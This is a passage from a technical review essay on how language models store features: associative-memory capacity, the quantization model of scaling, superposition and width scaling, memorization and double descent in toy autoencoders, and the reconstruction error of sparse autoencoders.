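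*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that associative memories can store a number of associations proportional to their number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. It extends the result to a small transformer that answers factual questions and can store the facts in either its attention part or its feed-forward part.

Trained language models store more per parameter than this simple memory. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of the facts they learned. The models held about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, over a range of widths and depths, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random sequences, which contain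 no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

The finding that width and depth make little difference supports the idea that capacity depends on the parameter count. But these measurements are of memorized data, and they don't convert into a number of features because some features take more bits to specify than others. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Model A, with 1.47 billion parameters, could hold about 5.3 billion bits. If its features were ANDs from unordered lists like the one in the example, at about 7 bits each, it could hold about 750 million of them. If each feature instead depended on 1,000 of 10,000 inputs, naming those inputs alone would take about 4,700 bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could hold only about 630,000 features. Both estimates assume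 that the model uses all its parameters to specify features, although it needs some to store facts.

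## Whether larger models hold more features or cleaner ones

A larger model may reach a lower loss because it has features that a smaller model lacks, or because it has the same features and reads them with less interference. Adler and Shavit's bounds limit how many features a network can compute with a given number of parameters, but they don't establish whether models use extra parameters for new features. Theories based on either explanation lead to the same smooth scaling curve, which is a problem for arguments like Katta's that use a model's loss to infer what it has learned.

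### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a language model learns indivisible pieces called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first.

Suppose that each token depends on one quantum, and that the quantum of rank r matters for a fraction p_r = 1/(Z·r^(1+α)) of tokens, where Z makes the fractions add up to 1. A token costs a nats if the model has the quantum and b nats if it doesn't. A model with the first n quanta then has the loss

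L = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

Replacing the sum with an integral from n to infinity gives n^−α/(αZ), so

L ≈ a + [(b − a)/(αZ)]·n^−α.

The exponent is α and not 1 + α because the loss depends on the total frequency of all the quanta the model has not yet learned. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss minus its floor, a, falls as N^−α.

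A quantum is a piece of computation, not a direction in activation space, but a model that learns one presumably needs features to go with it. On this account, larger models therefore have more features. Two premises of Katta's argument also hold on this account: only N matters for the loss, whatever the model's shape, and two models with the same loss have the same quanta, because both have learned the first n on the list.

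To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed such a power law, with α = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. For each subtask, networks below some size typically failed and networks above it succeeded. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent, and averaging over all the subtasks turned these jumps into a smooth power law.

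The evidence from language models is weaker. For six Pythia models the loss fell as N^−0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall as 1/rank^1.083. Michaud and colleagues tried to measure these frequencies by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well. They put two tokens in the same group if training on either would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing numerical sequences. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, group size fell roughly as 1/rank^1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent.

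The expected value is also uncertain, because the theory concerns the loss above the floor, whereas 0.083 describes the whole loss. Besiroglu and colleagues subtracted a floor when they refit the Chinchilla data and found an exponent of 0.35, which would require frequencies to fall as 1/rank^1.35. The measured 1.24 is compatible with either value of α. Halving the loss due to missing quanta takes about 4,200 times as many quanta if α is 0.083, but only about 7 times as many if it is 0.35.

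### An autoencoder with adjustable superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how the loss depends on width when features share dimensions. They used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with different data. Each input is a list of n feature values. Feature i is active with probability p_i, independently of the others, and an active feature has a random value between 0 and 2. On average, one feature is active per input in most of the experiments. A layer of width d stores the weighted sum of the feature directions, h, and estimates each feature as

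y_i = ReLU(⟨w_i, h⟩ + b_i),

where training sets the directions w_i and the biases b_i. The loss is the squared error, added up over all features. The largest experiments had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

In this model the degree of superposition normally depends on the data, because features share dimensions more when they are sparse and equally frequent. Liu and colleagues controlled it separately with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A feature then keeps its direction only if it reduces the loss enough to offset the shrinking. With enough decay, the model kept about one feature per dimension, mostly the frequent ones, and the other directions shrank to nearly zero. With negative weight decay, which pulls every direction towards length 1, the model kept a direction for every feature.

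With weak superposition, the loss was close to that of a model that reads its stored features perfectly and ignores the rest. That loss is 4/3 (the mean square of an active feature's value) times the total frequency of the missing features. If frequencies fall as 1/rank^(1+α) with α above 0, this total falls as d^−α, where d is the number of dimensions. This matches the quantization model, with dimensions in place of parameters. When frequencies fell exponentially or linearly instead, the loss did not follow a power law.

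With strong superposition, the loss was nearly a power law for all three kinds of data, with similar exponents: 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for power-law frequencies and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linear frequencies. The loss was lower than with weak superposition at the same width.

The squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap between feature directions. In d dimensions, the Welch bound implies that this squared overlap is on average at least about 1/d. The loss therefore falls as 1/d even though the stored features stay the same.

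Storing more features and storing them more cleanly can produce identical scaling curves. In the following example, one family of models stores one feature per dimension, with feature frequencies proportional to 1/rank², and the other stores a million features regardless of model size.

| Width | More features: number stored | More features: relative loss | Cleaner features: number stored | Cleaner features: mean squared overlap | Cleaner features: relative loss |
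|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1/2,000 | 1/2 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 1/4 | 1,000,000 | 1/4,000 | 1/4 |

We can distinguish the two explanations if we know how often each feature occurs. Suppose there are 50,000 features with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces the total frequency of the missing features by only 18%, but halves the mean squared overlap between features.

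### When frequencies fall steeply

The 1/d law has an exception. In the trained models with strong superposition, about d²/2 of the most frequent features, or all n features if n was smaller, had directions slightly longer than 1 and overlapped about as little as the Welch bound allows. Rarer features had shorter directions and larger overlaps. Liu and colleagues connect the number d²/2 with a theorem that at most d(d+1)/2 directions in d dimensions can all overlap equally.

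Katta needs capacity to grow quadratically while activation probabilities stay constant. These experiments show similar growth in ordinary superposition, but they fixed the average number of active features, so a model with more features had rarer ones.

If feature frequencies fall as 1/rank^(1+α), the total frequency of the features beyond the first d²/2 falls as d^(−2α). If these rare features are read badly at every width, their contribution to the loss falls at the same rate. The exponents Liu and colleagues measured were close to the larger of 1 and 2α, so the loss falls as 1/d unless frequencies fall faster than about 1/rank^1.5. Sun and colleagues say the 1/d result holds when frequencies are sufficiently balanced.

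It is surprising that the loss follows the larger exponent, because the slower-falling of two terms normally dominates at large widths. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on steeply falling frequencies prioritizes the most frequent features, so the rare ones dominate the loss. They observed the rule but did not derive it, and they cannot predict exactly where the change occurs. The loss also does not scale exactly as 1/d in every toy model of this kind. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 for widths from 32 to 512 and calls this roughly inverse. With that exponent, doubling the width cuts the loss by 59%, compared with 50% under 1/d.

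### The fit to language models

To apply the theory to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They took the feature's direction to be the token's row in the output matrix, which converts the last layer's activations into a score for every next token. They examined models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

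These models have vocabularies of over 50,000 tokens and widths of at most several thousand, yet no token's row had a length near zero, which is strong superposition by the toy model's standard. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d, though the data were noisy. Token frequencies fell roughly as 1/rank, well within the range where the toy model's loss falls as 1/d. The language models minimize a different loss, but Liu and colleagues argue that when overlaps are small, the width-dependent part of that loss is also proportional to the squared overlap.

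They measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/d^γ + a constant.

The fit allowed a different constant for each combination of family and collection but used the same C and γ for all of them, and it gave γ = 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent for the Chinchilla models was inferred indirectly. Their number of parameters, N, grows as d^2.52, and the loss falls as N^−0.35 in the refitted scaling law, so the loss falls as d^−0.88, with an uncertainty of 0.06 in the exponent.

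Both values are close to 1. If interference is the cause, wider models have lower loss because the same features interfere with each other less, and the scaling law with model size is partly a consequence of superposition.

### What the fit leaves open

Shi and colleagues accept that the fit supports an interpretation of the output matrix, but not that it identifies what makes the loss fall throughout the network. They object partly because tokens stand in for features. A language model presumably also represents properties such as "this text is a contract", and nobody knows how many of these there are or how often they occur. Results from the toy model partly address this concern, because the exponent hardly changed with the number of active features or, as long as the frequency distribution wasn't too steep, with how often each feature occurred. If more abstract features share a layer in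 the same way, their interference should also fall as 1/d.

Because the exponent is this robust, it can't be used to count features. At a width d of 4,096, the Welch bound on the mean squared overlap is 0.92/d for 50,000 features and almost exactly 1/d for 50 million, so a thousand times as many features raises the bound by only about 9%.

Shi and colleagues also point out that the analysis doesn't measure the intermediate layers, where most of the computation happens. Even for the output matrix, the overlaps are weak evidence, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so an untrained matrix would show the same trend. The measurement does make it unlikely that the tokens' directions are crowded into a small part of the space. The non-zero rows may have a simpler cause than a shortage of dimensions. A token with a row of zeros would always get a score of zero, and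 Liu and colleagues suggest that a model does better by giving an unlikely token a direction that makes its score negative.

A fit of loss against width alone also mixes in the effect of depth, because wider models usually have more layers. Liu and colleagues replied that existing models have nearly optimal shapes, so the losses due to width and depth should be similar in size and fall at similar rates. This reply assumes an effect of depth that they had not measured. Liu and Gore later answered the objection better with a formula that has a separate term for depth. With the exponents for width and depth both fixed at 1, the formula fits the Chinchilla losses well. They concede that the evidence from Pythia on width and depth is less conclusive, because the models cover a limited range of sizes.

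That formula may explain why the indirect estimate for Chinchilla is below 1. If N grows as d^2.52 and is roughly 12d²ℓ, then the number of layers ℓ grows as d^0.52, and the depth term, which is proportional to 1/ℓ, falls as d^−0.52. Near the best shape, the width term is twice the depth term, so their sum falls with an exponent of about (2 × 1 + 0.52)/3 = 0.84. This is within the uncertainty of the 0.88 that Liu and colleagues inferred.

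The hardest objection to answer is that other mechanisms could produce the same exponent. The quantization model fits the same Chinchilla data if the frequencies of the quanta fall as 1/rank^1.35, which is consistent with the crude measurement by Michaud and colleagues. A loss proportional to 1/d could also arise if a wider network averages more noisy copies of the same computation. Liu and colleagues reply that such averaging applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires, whereas language models have far more to represent than they have dimensions. This is a reason to prefer their explanation, but it assumes that the extra features matter for the loss.

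The loss on individual tokens should help decide between the two accounts. If size adds skills, the loss on a token that needs one particular skill should drop suddenly at some size, but if size reduces interference, it should fall gradually. Michaud and colleagues found some sudden drops in Pythia, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They interpret this as a sign that most tokens depend on many quanta, their term for discrete skills. They also acknowledge that what models learn may not be discrete, and that some of the sudden drops may be noise, since they had only one training run per size. Cleaner features would produce gradual improvement, but many small skills could too.

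An experiment that changes interference directly would be more informative. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss responds to changes in width or feature statistics. A test of this kind succeeds in the toy model, where changing the weight decay changes the superposition and with it the loss. For language models, Liu and colleagues can only point to designs such as nGPT, which keeps activations and the rows of its weight matrices at a fixed length and trains faster. They think nGPT may train faster because it encourages superposition, but the fixed lengths could help training in other ways.

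### A transition between the two mechanisms

Both mechanisms can occur in the same toy model at different widths. Guo and colleagues' models left out some features below a critical width and represented all of them above it, and the loss behaved differently in the two ranges.

Suppose k of n equally frequent features are active on average. Each feature the model leaves out adds an error that doesn't depend on the model's width. If the model left out every feature, the total squared error per input would be about 4k/3. Models much narrower than the critical width leave out most features, so their loss stays close to this value and falls slowly as they get wider and represent more features.

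Well above the critical width, all the error comes from interference. Each reading contains noise with a variance proportional to k/d. The bias has to be negative enough to keep this noise from activating the many inactive features, and it therefore also distorts the readings of the k active ones. With values between 0 and 2, the total squared error per input is approximately

(2k²/3d)·ln(n/k).

This falls as 1/d, as Liu and colleagues found. It grows roughly as k², where k is the number of active features, whereas they found it proportional to k. However, they had at most about seven active features on average, and the formula assumes many.

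A model should represent a feature when the resulting interference adds less error than leaving the feature out. The two errors are equal at a critical width of d = (k/2)·ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this is about 130 dimensions. The estimate is rough because the interference formula is accurate only at larger widths, but it explains why the critical width grows as k·log(n/k).

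A model can add features while using superposition. Guo and colleagues found that even below the critical width, their models represented more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues also prove that, for independent and sparse features, storing one feature per dimension is never the best arrangement. Giving an extra feature the direction opposite to an existing one causes less error than leaving it out, as with the two rare features that shared one dimension. The weak superposition that Liu and colleagues studied therefore resulted from weight decay.

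When some features are more frequent than others, the trained models give the frequent ones more room, which reduces their interference and lowers the overall loss. The simplest version of Guo and colleagues' theory leaves out this effect because it treats all represented features alike. They corrected it for slightly unequal frequencies, but frequencies in language may be far more unequal. They also assume linear representation and mostly independent features, and they have not tested the transition in other architectures.

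There is some evidence of the transition in language models. Sarkar and Deka (2026), cited by Guo and colleagues, trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. The narrow models' loss levelled off below a width that scaled as k·log(n/k), which Sarkar and Deka attribute to missing features. A family of language models could therefore gain features up to a certain width and mainly precision beyond it. If some features are much more common than others, wider models might add rare features and read common ones more cleanly at the same time.

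### Consequences for the two transformers

Katta treats scaling laws as an outside constraint that a theory of superposition must satisfy. But if Liu and colleagues are right that superposition itself produces much of the scaling law, the smooth fall in loss with size is not evidence against superposition. Any contradiction would have to come from comparing A with B.

That comparison also changes if the toy models apply to every layer. If each feature sits in one layer, as Katta assumes, B's layers have four times as many active features as A's but only twice the width, so the variance of the interference, which is proportional to k/d, is twice as large in B. The extra interference makes B's readings noisier but does not make its features impossible to store. A limit like Katta's applies again only near the critical width, which is four times as large for B's layers as for A's. If A's layers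 are less than twice their critical width, B's layers are below theirs, and B would perform better with some features left out.

B should then have a higher loss than A, because it has more interference and fewer layers in which to compute. In the largest such pairs in Fahim and Karim's experiments, the wide model's loss was not clearly higher. This suggests either that many features persist through several layers, which would leave B less crowded, or that interference inside the layers is not what limits these models.

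Equal losses would not show that A and B have the same features. In the quantization model, equal losses would imply the same quanta. But where interference matters, a model with more features and noisier readings can have the same loss as one with fewer features and cleaner readings. Liu and colleagues expect that models with the same loss may differ in their degree of superposition, and that this could affect abilities such as reasoning.

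The loss curve is also a poor way to count features. In the formula of Guo and colleagues, the number of features n appears only inside a logarithm. With 100 features active, increasing n from a million to a billion raises the loss by 75%. Increasing the number of active features from 100 to 134, with n fixed at a million, raises it by the same amount. Guo and colleagues suggest that one might estimate n indirectly from the loss and the critical width, but the critical width also depends on the logarithm of n. Even if we knew that 100 features were active, a 10% error in the critical width would change an estimate of a million features by a factor of about 2.5.

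## How the amount of training data changes what is stored

Katta compares models of different shape, so the argument uses only the part of a scaling law that depends on the number of parameters N and leaves out the term for the number of training tokens D. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the data term accounts for nearly half of Chinchilla's reducible loss. If more data lowers the loss by teaching a model more features, two models of the same size trained on different amounts of data can store different numbers of features. With very little data, a model may not store features at all.

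### Storing examples instead of features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on limited data. Instead of assuming an endless supply of inputs, as Elhage and colleagues had, they drew T inputs once and trained on the whole set for 50,000 steps. Each input had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, so about ten were active at a time. They scaled every input to length 1. The network compressed each input into two dimensions and reconstructed it with a linear map, a bias and a ReLU.

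When the number of training examples, T, was small, the network stored the examples themselves. Their activation vectors formed a regular polygon with T corners, while the feature directions looked disordered. When T was several thousand, the network stored features instead. The directions of five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995.

A short construction shows how two dimensions can hold so many examples. Suppose that no two examples share an active feature, and put their activation vectors h_1, …, h_T at the corners of a regular polygon with radius r. If a feature has the value x in example i, give it the direction x·h_i and the bias −x·r²·cos(2π/T). On any other example, the inner product of the two activation vectors is at most r²·cos(2π/T), so the ReLU outputs zero. On example i itself, the output is

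x·r²·[1 − cos(2π/T)],

which equals x if r² = 1/[1 − cos(2π/T)]. The reconstruction is then perfect for any T. The radius must grow as the corners get closer together, from 1.2 for five examples to 6.8 for 30. Weight decay penalizes such growth. In the experiments, the vectors were longest at about 30 examples.

Training examples suit superposition because only one is present at a time. *Paper Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a LessWrong page about this work, calls a single example the sparsest possible feature. Henighan and colleagues suggest that language models might memorize passages of text in superposition, since giving every passage its own neuron would be very wasteful.

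### The peak in test loss

Between the two cases, the error on new inputs rose before it fell again. This pattern, in which more data first makes a model worse, is a form of double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged over four random training sets of each size, so one unlucky sample does not explain the rise. They also varied the number of hidden dimensions and found regions where either a larger model or more data increased this error.

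Linear regression shows how such a peak can arise. Sun and colleagues fitted 128 unknown coefficients to noisy data. The median error was 0.60 with 64 examples, 19.9 with 128 and 0.09 with 256. With as many examples as unknowns, the fit must pass through every noisy point, so combinations of coefficients that the data barely constrain take on huge values. Without noise, the peak disappears. The autoencoder's targets contain no noise either, but Henighan and colleagues think the unavoidable error from squeezing 10,000 features into two dimensions has the same effect. Sun and colleagues are more cautious and offer regression only as an illustration.

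Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, but features became dominant at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the test loss between the two cases reached 5,000 instead of about 1.01. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn replicated some of the findings with a tenth as many features, which were also less sparse. He also found double descent with other loss functions.

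Jermyn then found that when a network starts to learn features depends on how often each feature occurs. Over a range of sparsities, networks learned features once the training set contained each one about ten times. This means T ≈ 10/p, where T is the number of training examples and p is the probability that a feature occurs in an example. The rule was less exact in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. Stronger weight decay did not make the change happen at a smaller training set size, as it should have if networks stopped storing examples because weight decay penalized it too heavily.

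He also repeated one example several times in a training set of 30,000. Two or three copies made no difference. With five copies, the network stored the example alongside four features, and the example displaced the fifth feature. Examples and features can therefore compete for the same space.

### Two qualifications

The original team later revised its account of the intermediate case, attributing the disorder to a failure of optimization (Jermyn, Olah and Henighan, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2023). When they tried many learning rates, storing examples gave the lowest training loss for datasets of up to about 500,000 examples. Above that size, storing features abruptly became better. If p was still 0.001, each feature occurred about 500 times at this threshold, compared with ten at the earlier one. The earlier threshold therefore describes the solution that training tends to find,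 which may not have the lowest training loss.

The memorizing solutions also changed with the size of the training set. At p = 0.001, two random examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, but in a set of 1,000, each example shares one with about ten others. Perfect storage is impossible with this much overlap, and the best networks stored clusters of related examples. A cluster defined by a shared property is something like a feature, so the distinction between examples and features is less sharp than it appears from the polygons.

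The second qualification comes from Sun and colleagues' version of the experiment. They used 1,000 features with p = 0.01 and two hidden dimensions, and trained five networks at each of 22 training-set sizes, from 3 to 40,000 examples. The following table compares the networks' average loss with the loss from always predicting the average training example. Always predicting zero would give a loss of about 1.

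| Training examples | Average occurrences of each feature | Training loss | Test loss | Test loss of predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.0000 | 1.1026 | 1.3185 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.8015 | 1.0093 | 1.0114 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.9606 | 1.5340 | 0.9947 |
| 1,395 | 14 | 0.9807 | 1.0000 | 0.9934 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 0.9923 | 0.9932 | 0.9924 |

Test loss peaks at 500 examples, where each feature occurs about five times, and is back to 1 by the time each feature occurs 14 times, which fits Jermyn's threshold of ten. But the networks did worse than the mean at every size from 100 examples upwards, and were still slightly worse at 40,000. Sun and colleagues warn that the second fall in test loss is therefore not evidence that the networks learned useful features.

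Better predictions could provide little evidence in this task, because reconstructing five of 1,000 equally common features perfectly would lower the loss by only about 0.005. Sun and colleagues also trained for 3,000 steps, whereas Henighan and colleagues trained for 50,000 and considered that number important. The case for learned features at large T therefore depends on the pentagon rather than on better predictions.

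### How many skills a dataset can teach

In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, where a model learns discrete skills in order of frequency, the amount of data limits the number of skills directly. Suppose a model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. As before, the skill of rank r is useful on a fraction 1/(Z·r^(1+α)) of examples, so a dataset of D examples contains about D/(Z·r^(1+α)) that use it. The last skill the model can learn is the one for which this number equals τ. The number of skills is therefore

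n = [D/(Zτ)]^(1/(1+α)).

The number of skills a model learns, n, grows as D^(1/(1+α)), where D is the amount of training data. The reducible loss is proportional to n^−α, so it falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.35, the model learns about 5.5 times as many skills from ten times as much data, provided it has enough parameters for them.

This derivation assumes that the model sees the same data many times. Language models usually see most of their data once, so the number of training steps may limit what they learn instead. Michaud and colleagues suppose that learning a skill takes a number of steps inversely proportional to its frequency. The same algebra then gives the same exponent for steps as for data.

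Michaud and colleagues tested the data limit on their 500 parity subtasks, using training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. Networks learned each subtask once the amount of data passed a rough threshold, starting with the common ones, and the loss fell broadly as predicted. They recorded each network's loss at its lowest point during training, which would hide most of any harm that memorization caused later.

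For language models, the theory can be checked against the scaling laws already described, by calculating the data exponent from the fitted size exponent.

| Fit | Size exponent α | Predicted data exponent α/(1+α) | Fitted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

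The prediction is too low in all three cases, and the error is largest for the corrected Chinchilla fit. The theory also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the size exponent, which is true only of the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues. The simple version of the theory does not fit well, but the theory could still hold if rare skills needed fewer examples than common ones.

### Loss as a function of training time

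Liu and Gore argue that the data term has little to do with which skills a dataset contains. In their account, the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time, which they define as the sum of the learning rates over all steps and write as τ (unrelated to the threshold above). They attribute this to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. A softmax gives a token a probability of 1 only if its score is infinitely far above the others. As predictions become more confident, the gradient shrinks and training slows down.

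If the part of the loss due to incomplete training is proportional to τ^(−1/3), halving it takes eight times as much training. It falls at a rate proportional to τ^(−4/3), and therefore to its own fourth power. In plain gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so the gradient's length must shrink in proportion to the square of the remaining loss from incomplete training.

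When a model sees each token once and the learning rate and batch size stay the same, training time is proportional to the number of training tokens, D. The data exponent should then be 1/3, which lies between the values from the two Chinchilla fits, 0.28 and 0.37. Liu and Gore also fitted eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters at 13 points in training. After they subtracted the loss that each model was approaching, the eight curves nearly coincided. When they let the exponent vary for four of the models, the fitted values were between 0.31 and 0.37.

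These fits favour an exponent near 1/3 but do not identify its cause, because tokens and training steps increase together when a model sees each token once. Repeating a fixed dataset would separate them. The first derivation by Michaud and colleagues predicts that repetition adds no skills once the model has learned those with enough examples. Liu and Gore expect further steps to keep lowering the loss, as long as the data are varied enough. They also mention a theory that predicts exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of language. That theory agrees with early training, so both kinds of explanation may hold at different stages.

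### Learning features in order or all at once

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* examines whether superposition itself changes the order of learning. In its toy task, a student network learns to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed factor. Feature frequencies fall as 1/rank^(1+α), and the factors fall as 1/rank^s. The network trains on new inputs at every step, so it cannot memorize a training set.

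Without superposition, every feature has its own dimension and the student learns it independently, at a rate proportional to its frequency. After time t, it has learned the features up to a rank proportional to t^(1/(1+α)). Adding up the squared errors for the rest gives a loss that falls as t^−γ, with

γ = (α + 2s)/(1 + α).

If all factors are equal, s is 0 and the exponent is α/(1+α), the same as in the quantization model. Experimental results closely matched this formula.

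A fixed random map created superposition by compressing the features into 128 to 512 dimensions. With superposition, the exponent was about 1 in the middle of training, whatever the frequencies and factors. Without it, the formula gives an exponent of only 0.09 for α = 0.1 and s = 0. The random map mixed common and rare features, so the student learned all of them at similar rates. After 1,000 units of training time, the student with superposition had partly learned all 1,024 features, while the one without it had learned about 400 well and the rest hardly at all.

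The exponent of 1 was measured rather than derived, and it appeared only with a ReLU and a bias. The student without superposition had neither, so the two students differed in more than their number of dimensions. Language models also learn their feature directions, which were fixed in this experiment, and their exponent is closer to 1/3. The experiment still shows that the number of learned features can be ambiguous during training, because it depends on how well a model must represent a feature for it to count as learned.

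### Equal size without equal contents

Equal N can guarantee an equal number of features only if D and the course of training are also equal. Katta gives models A and B the same data, but models of different shapes often train best at different learning rates. If B's learning rate were twice A's, B would accumulate twice as much training time over the same tokens, and its training term in Liu and Gore's formula would be 21% smaller.

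Language models cannot memorize most of their training data. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter can store at most 0.18 bits per token. That is about 7% of the 2.6 bits per token that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated as irreducible in their refit. But Jermyn's repeated example suggests that a model could store some frequently repeated passages alongside its features.

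Such passages take up little room in a layer. A model processes at most one of them at a time, so a million of them add at most one active item, although recognizing them requires parameters. They also hardly affect the loss on new text. Models A and B could therefore have the same size, data and test loss but store different numbers of items, without either exceeding the packing bound.

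## What sparse linear dictionaries miss in real models

Katta disputes the claim that sparse features, each with its own direction, fully explain what a layer represents. Trained models offer a way to test this claim. If it is true, a large enough dictionary of directions should reproduce a layer's activations almost exactly while using only a few directions at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attempt this, but so far they have always left some reconstruction error, and it is hard to tell whether that error comes from the model or from the SAE.

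### How an SAE's error should behave

An SAE learns m directions v_1, …, v_m, usually many more than the layer's width d. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into one number per direction,

a = ReLU(E(h − c) + b),

and its decoder adds the directions up again:

ĥ = c + a_1v_1 + … + a_mv_m.

Training adjusts the matrix E, the directions and the constant vectors b and c to make the squared error |h − ĥ|² small, while a penalty on the total size of the a_j keeps most of them at zero. The penalty also shrinks the values that should be large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest values for each input.

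Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out how the error should fall if activations are only sparse sums of features. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, the feature directions are perpendicular, and the feature of rank i is active on a fraction p_i of inputs proportional to 1/i^(1+α). A missing feature adds an error of 1 whenever it is active, so the best dictionary of m entries has one for each of the m most common features. The remaining error then falls as m^−α, as in the quantization model, and approaches zero as the dictionary grows.

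This prediction assumes that the SAE can use as many entries as there are active features. If 200 equally strong features are active and the SAE can use only 128 entries, it can reproduce at most 64% of the vector's squared length, unless some entries stand for combinations of features. A floor at fixed k is therefore possible even if the hypothesis is true.

A low error would not prove the hypothesis either. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce any activations with a single active entry, because it could have a direction for every point. For noise that fills all d dimensions, the squared error of a dictionary with m entries, one active at a time, falls roughly as m^(−2/d). At a width of 4,096, doubling the dictionary would lower this error by only about 0.03%, so at any practical size the error from noise would look irreducible.

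### Dictionaries with millions of entries

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million entries on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the layers. They trained the largest on 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of its entries were dead, meaning they never became active in 10 million tokens. They compare this with an SAE that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only 12 million of 34 million entries were alive.

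For GPT-4, the error depended on the dictionary size m and the number of active entries k as follows:

error = 0.61·k^0.26·m^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.267·k^−0.085.

Always predicting the average activation gives an error of 1. The last term is a floor that doesn't depend on m, and including it made the fits substantially better. The table below gives values calculated from the formula.

| Active entries k | Error with 131,072 entries | Error with 16 million entries | Floor |
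|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

With 128 active entries and a dictionary of 16 million, the floor accounts for about three quarters of the remaining error. Raising the number of active entries from 32 to 512 lowers the floor only from 0.20 to 0.16. A shortage of active entries therefore probably doesn't fully explain the floor, although a long tail of weak features could produce the same slow decline. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise.

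The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of their largest SAE, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A more common score compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by setting the activations to zero, and by that measure the same SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues consider this score misleading, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

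### Dark matter

Researchers call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) splits this error vector, e = h − ĥ, into a linear and a nonlinear part. The linear error is Th, where T is the linear map that brings Th closest to e, and the nonlinear error is the remainder, e − Th.

The error is split this way because features missing from the dictionary should mostly end up in the linear error. If they lie in dimensions that the learned features leave free, T can project h onto those dimensions. The SAE also makes its own mistakes, such as leaving an entry at zero when its feature is weakly active. These mistakes depend on thresholds, so a linear map should predict them badly.

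Engels and colleagues applied this to public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Depending on the SAE, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. At the middle layers with the most SAEs to compare, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew more than tenfold, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. The same was true of individual tokens. At some other layers, the nonlinear error also seemed to shrink a little, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

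If the split works as intended, larger dictionaries find features that smaller ones miss, and the constant part is largely error that the SAE introduces. In support of this reading, a new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its entries were somewhat harder to interpret. These differences are small, but they suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features.

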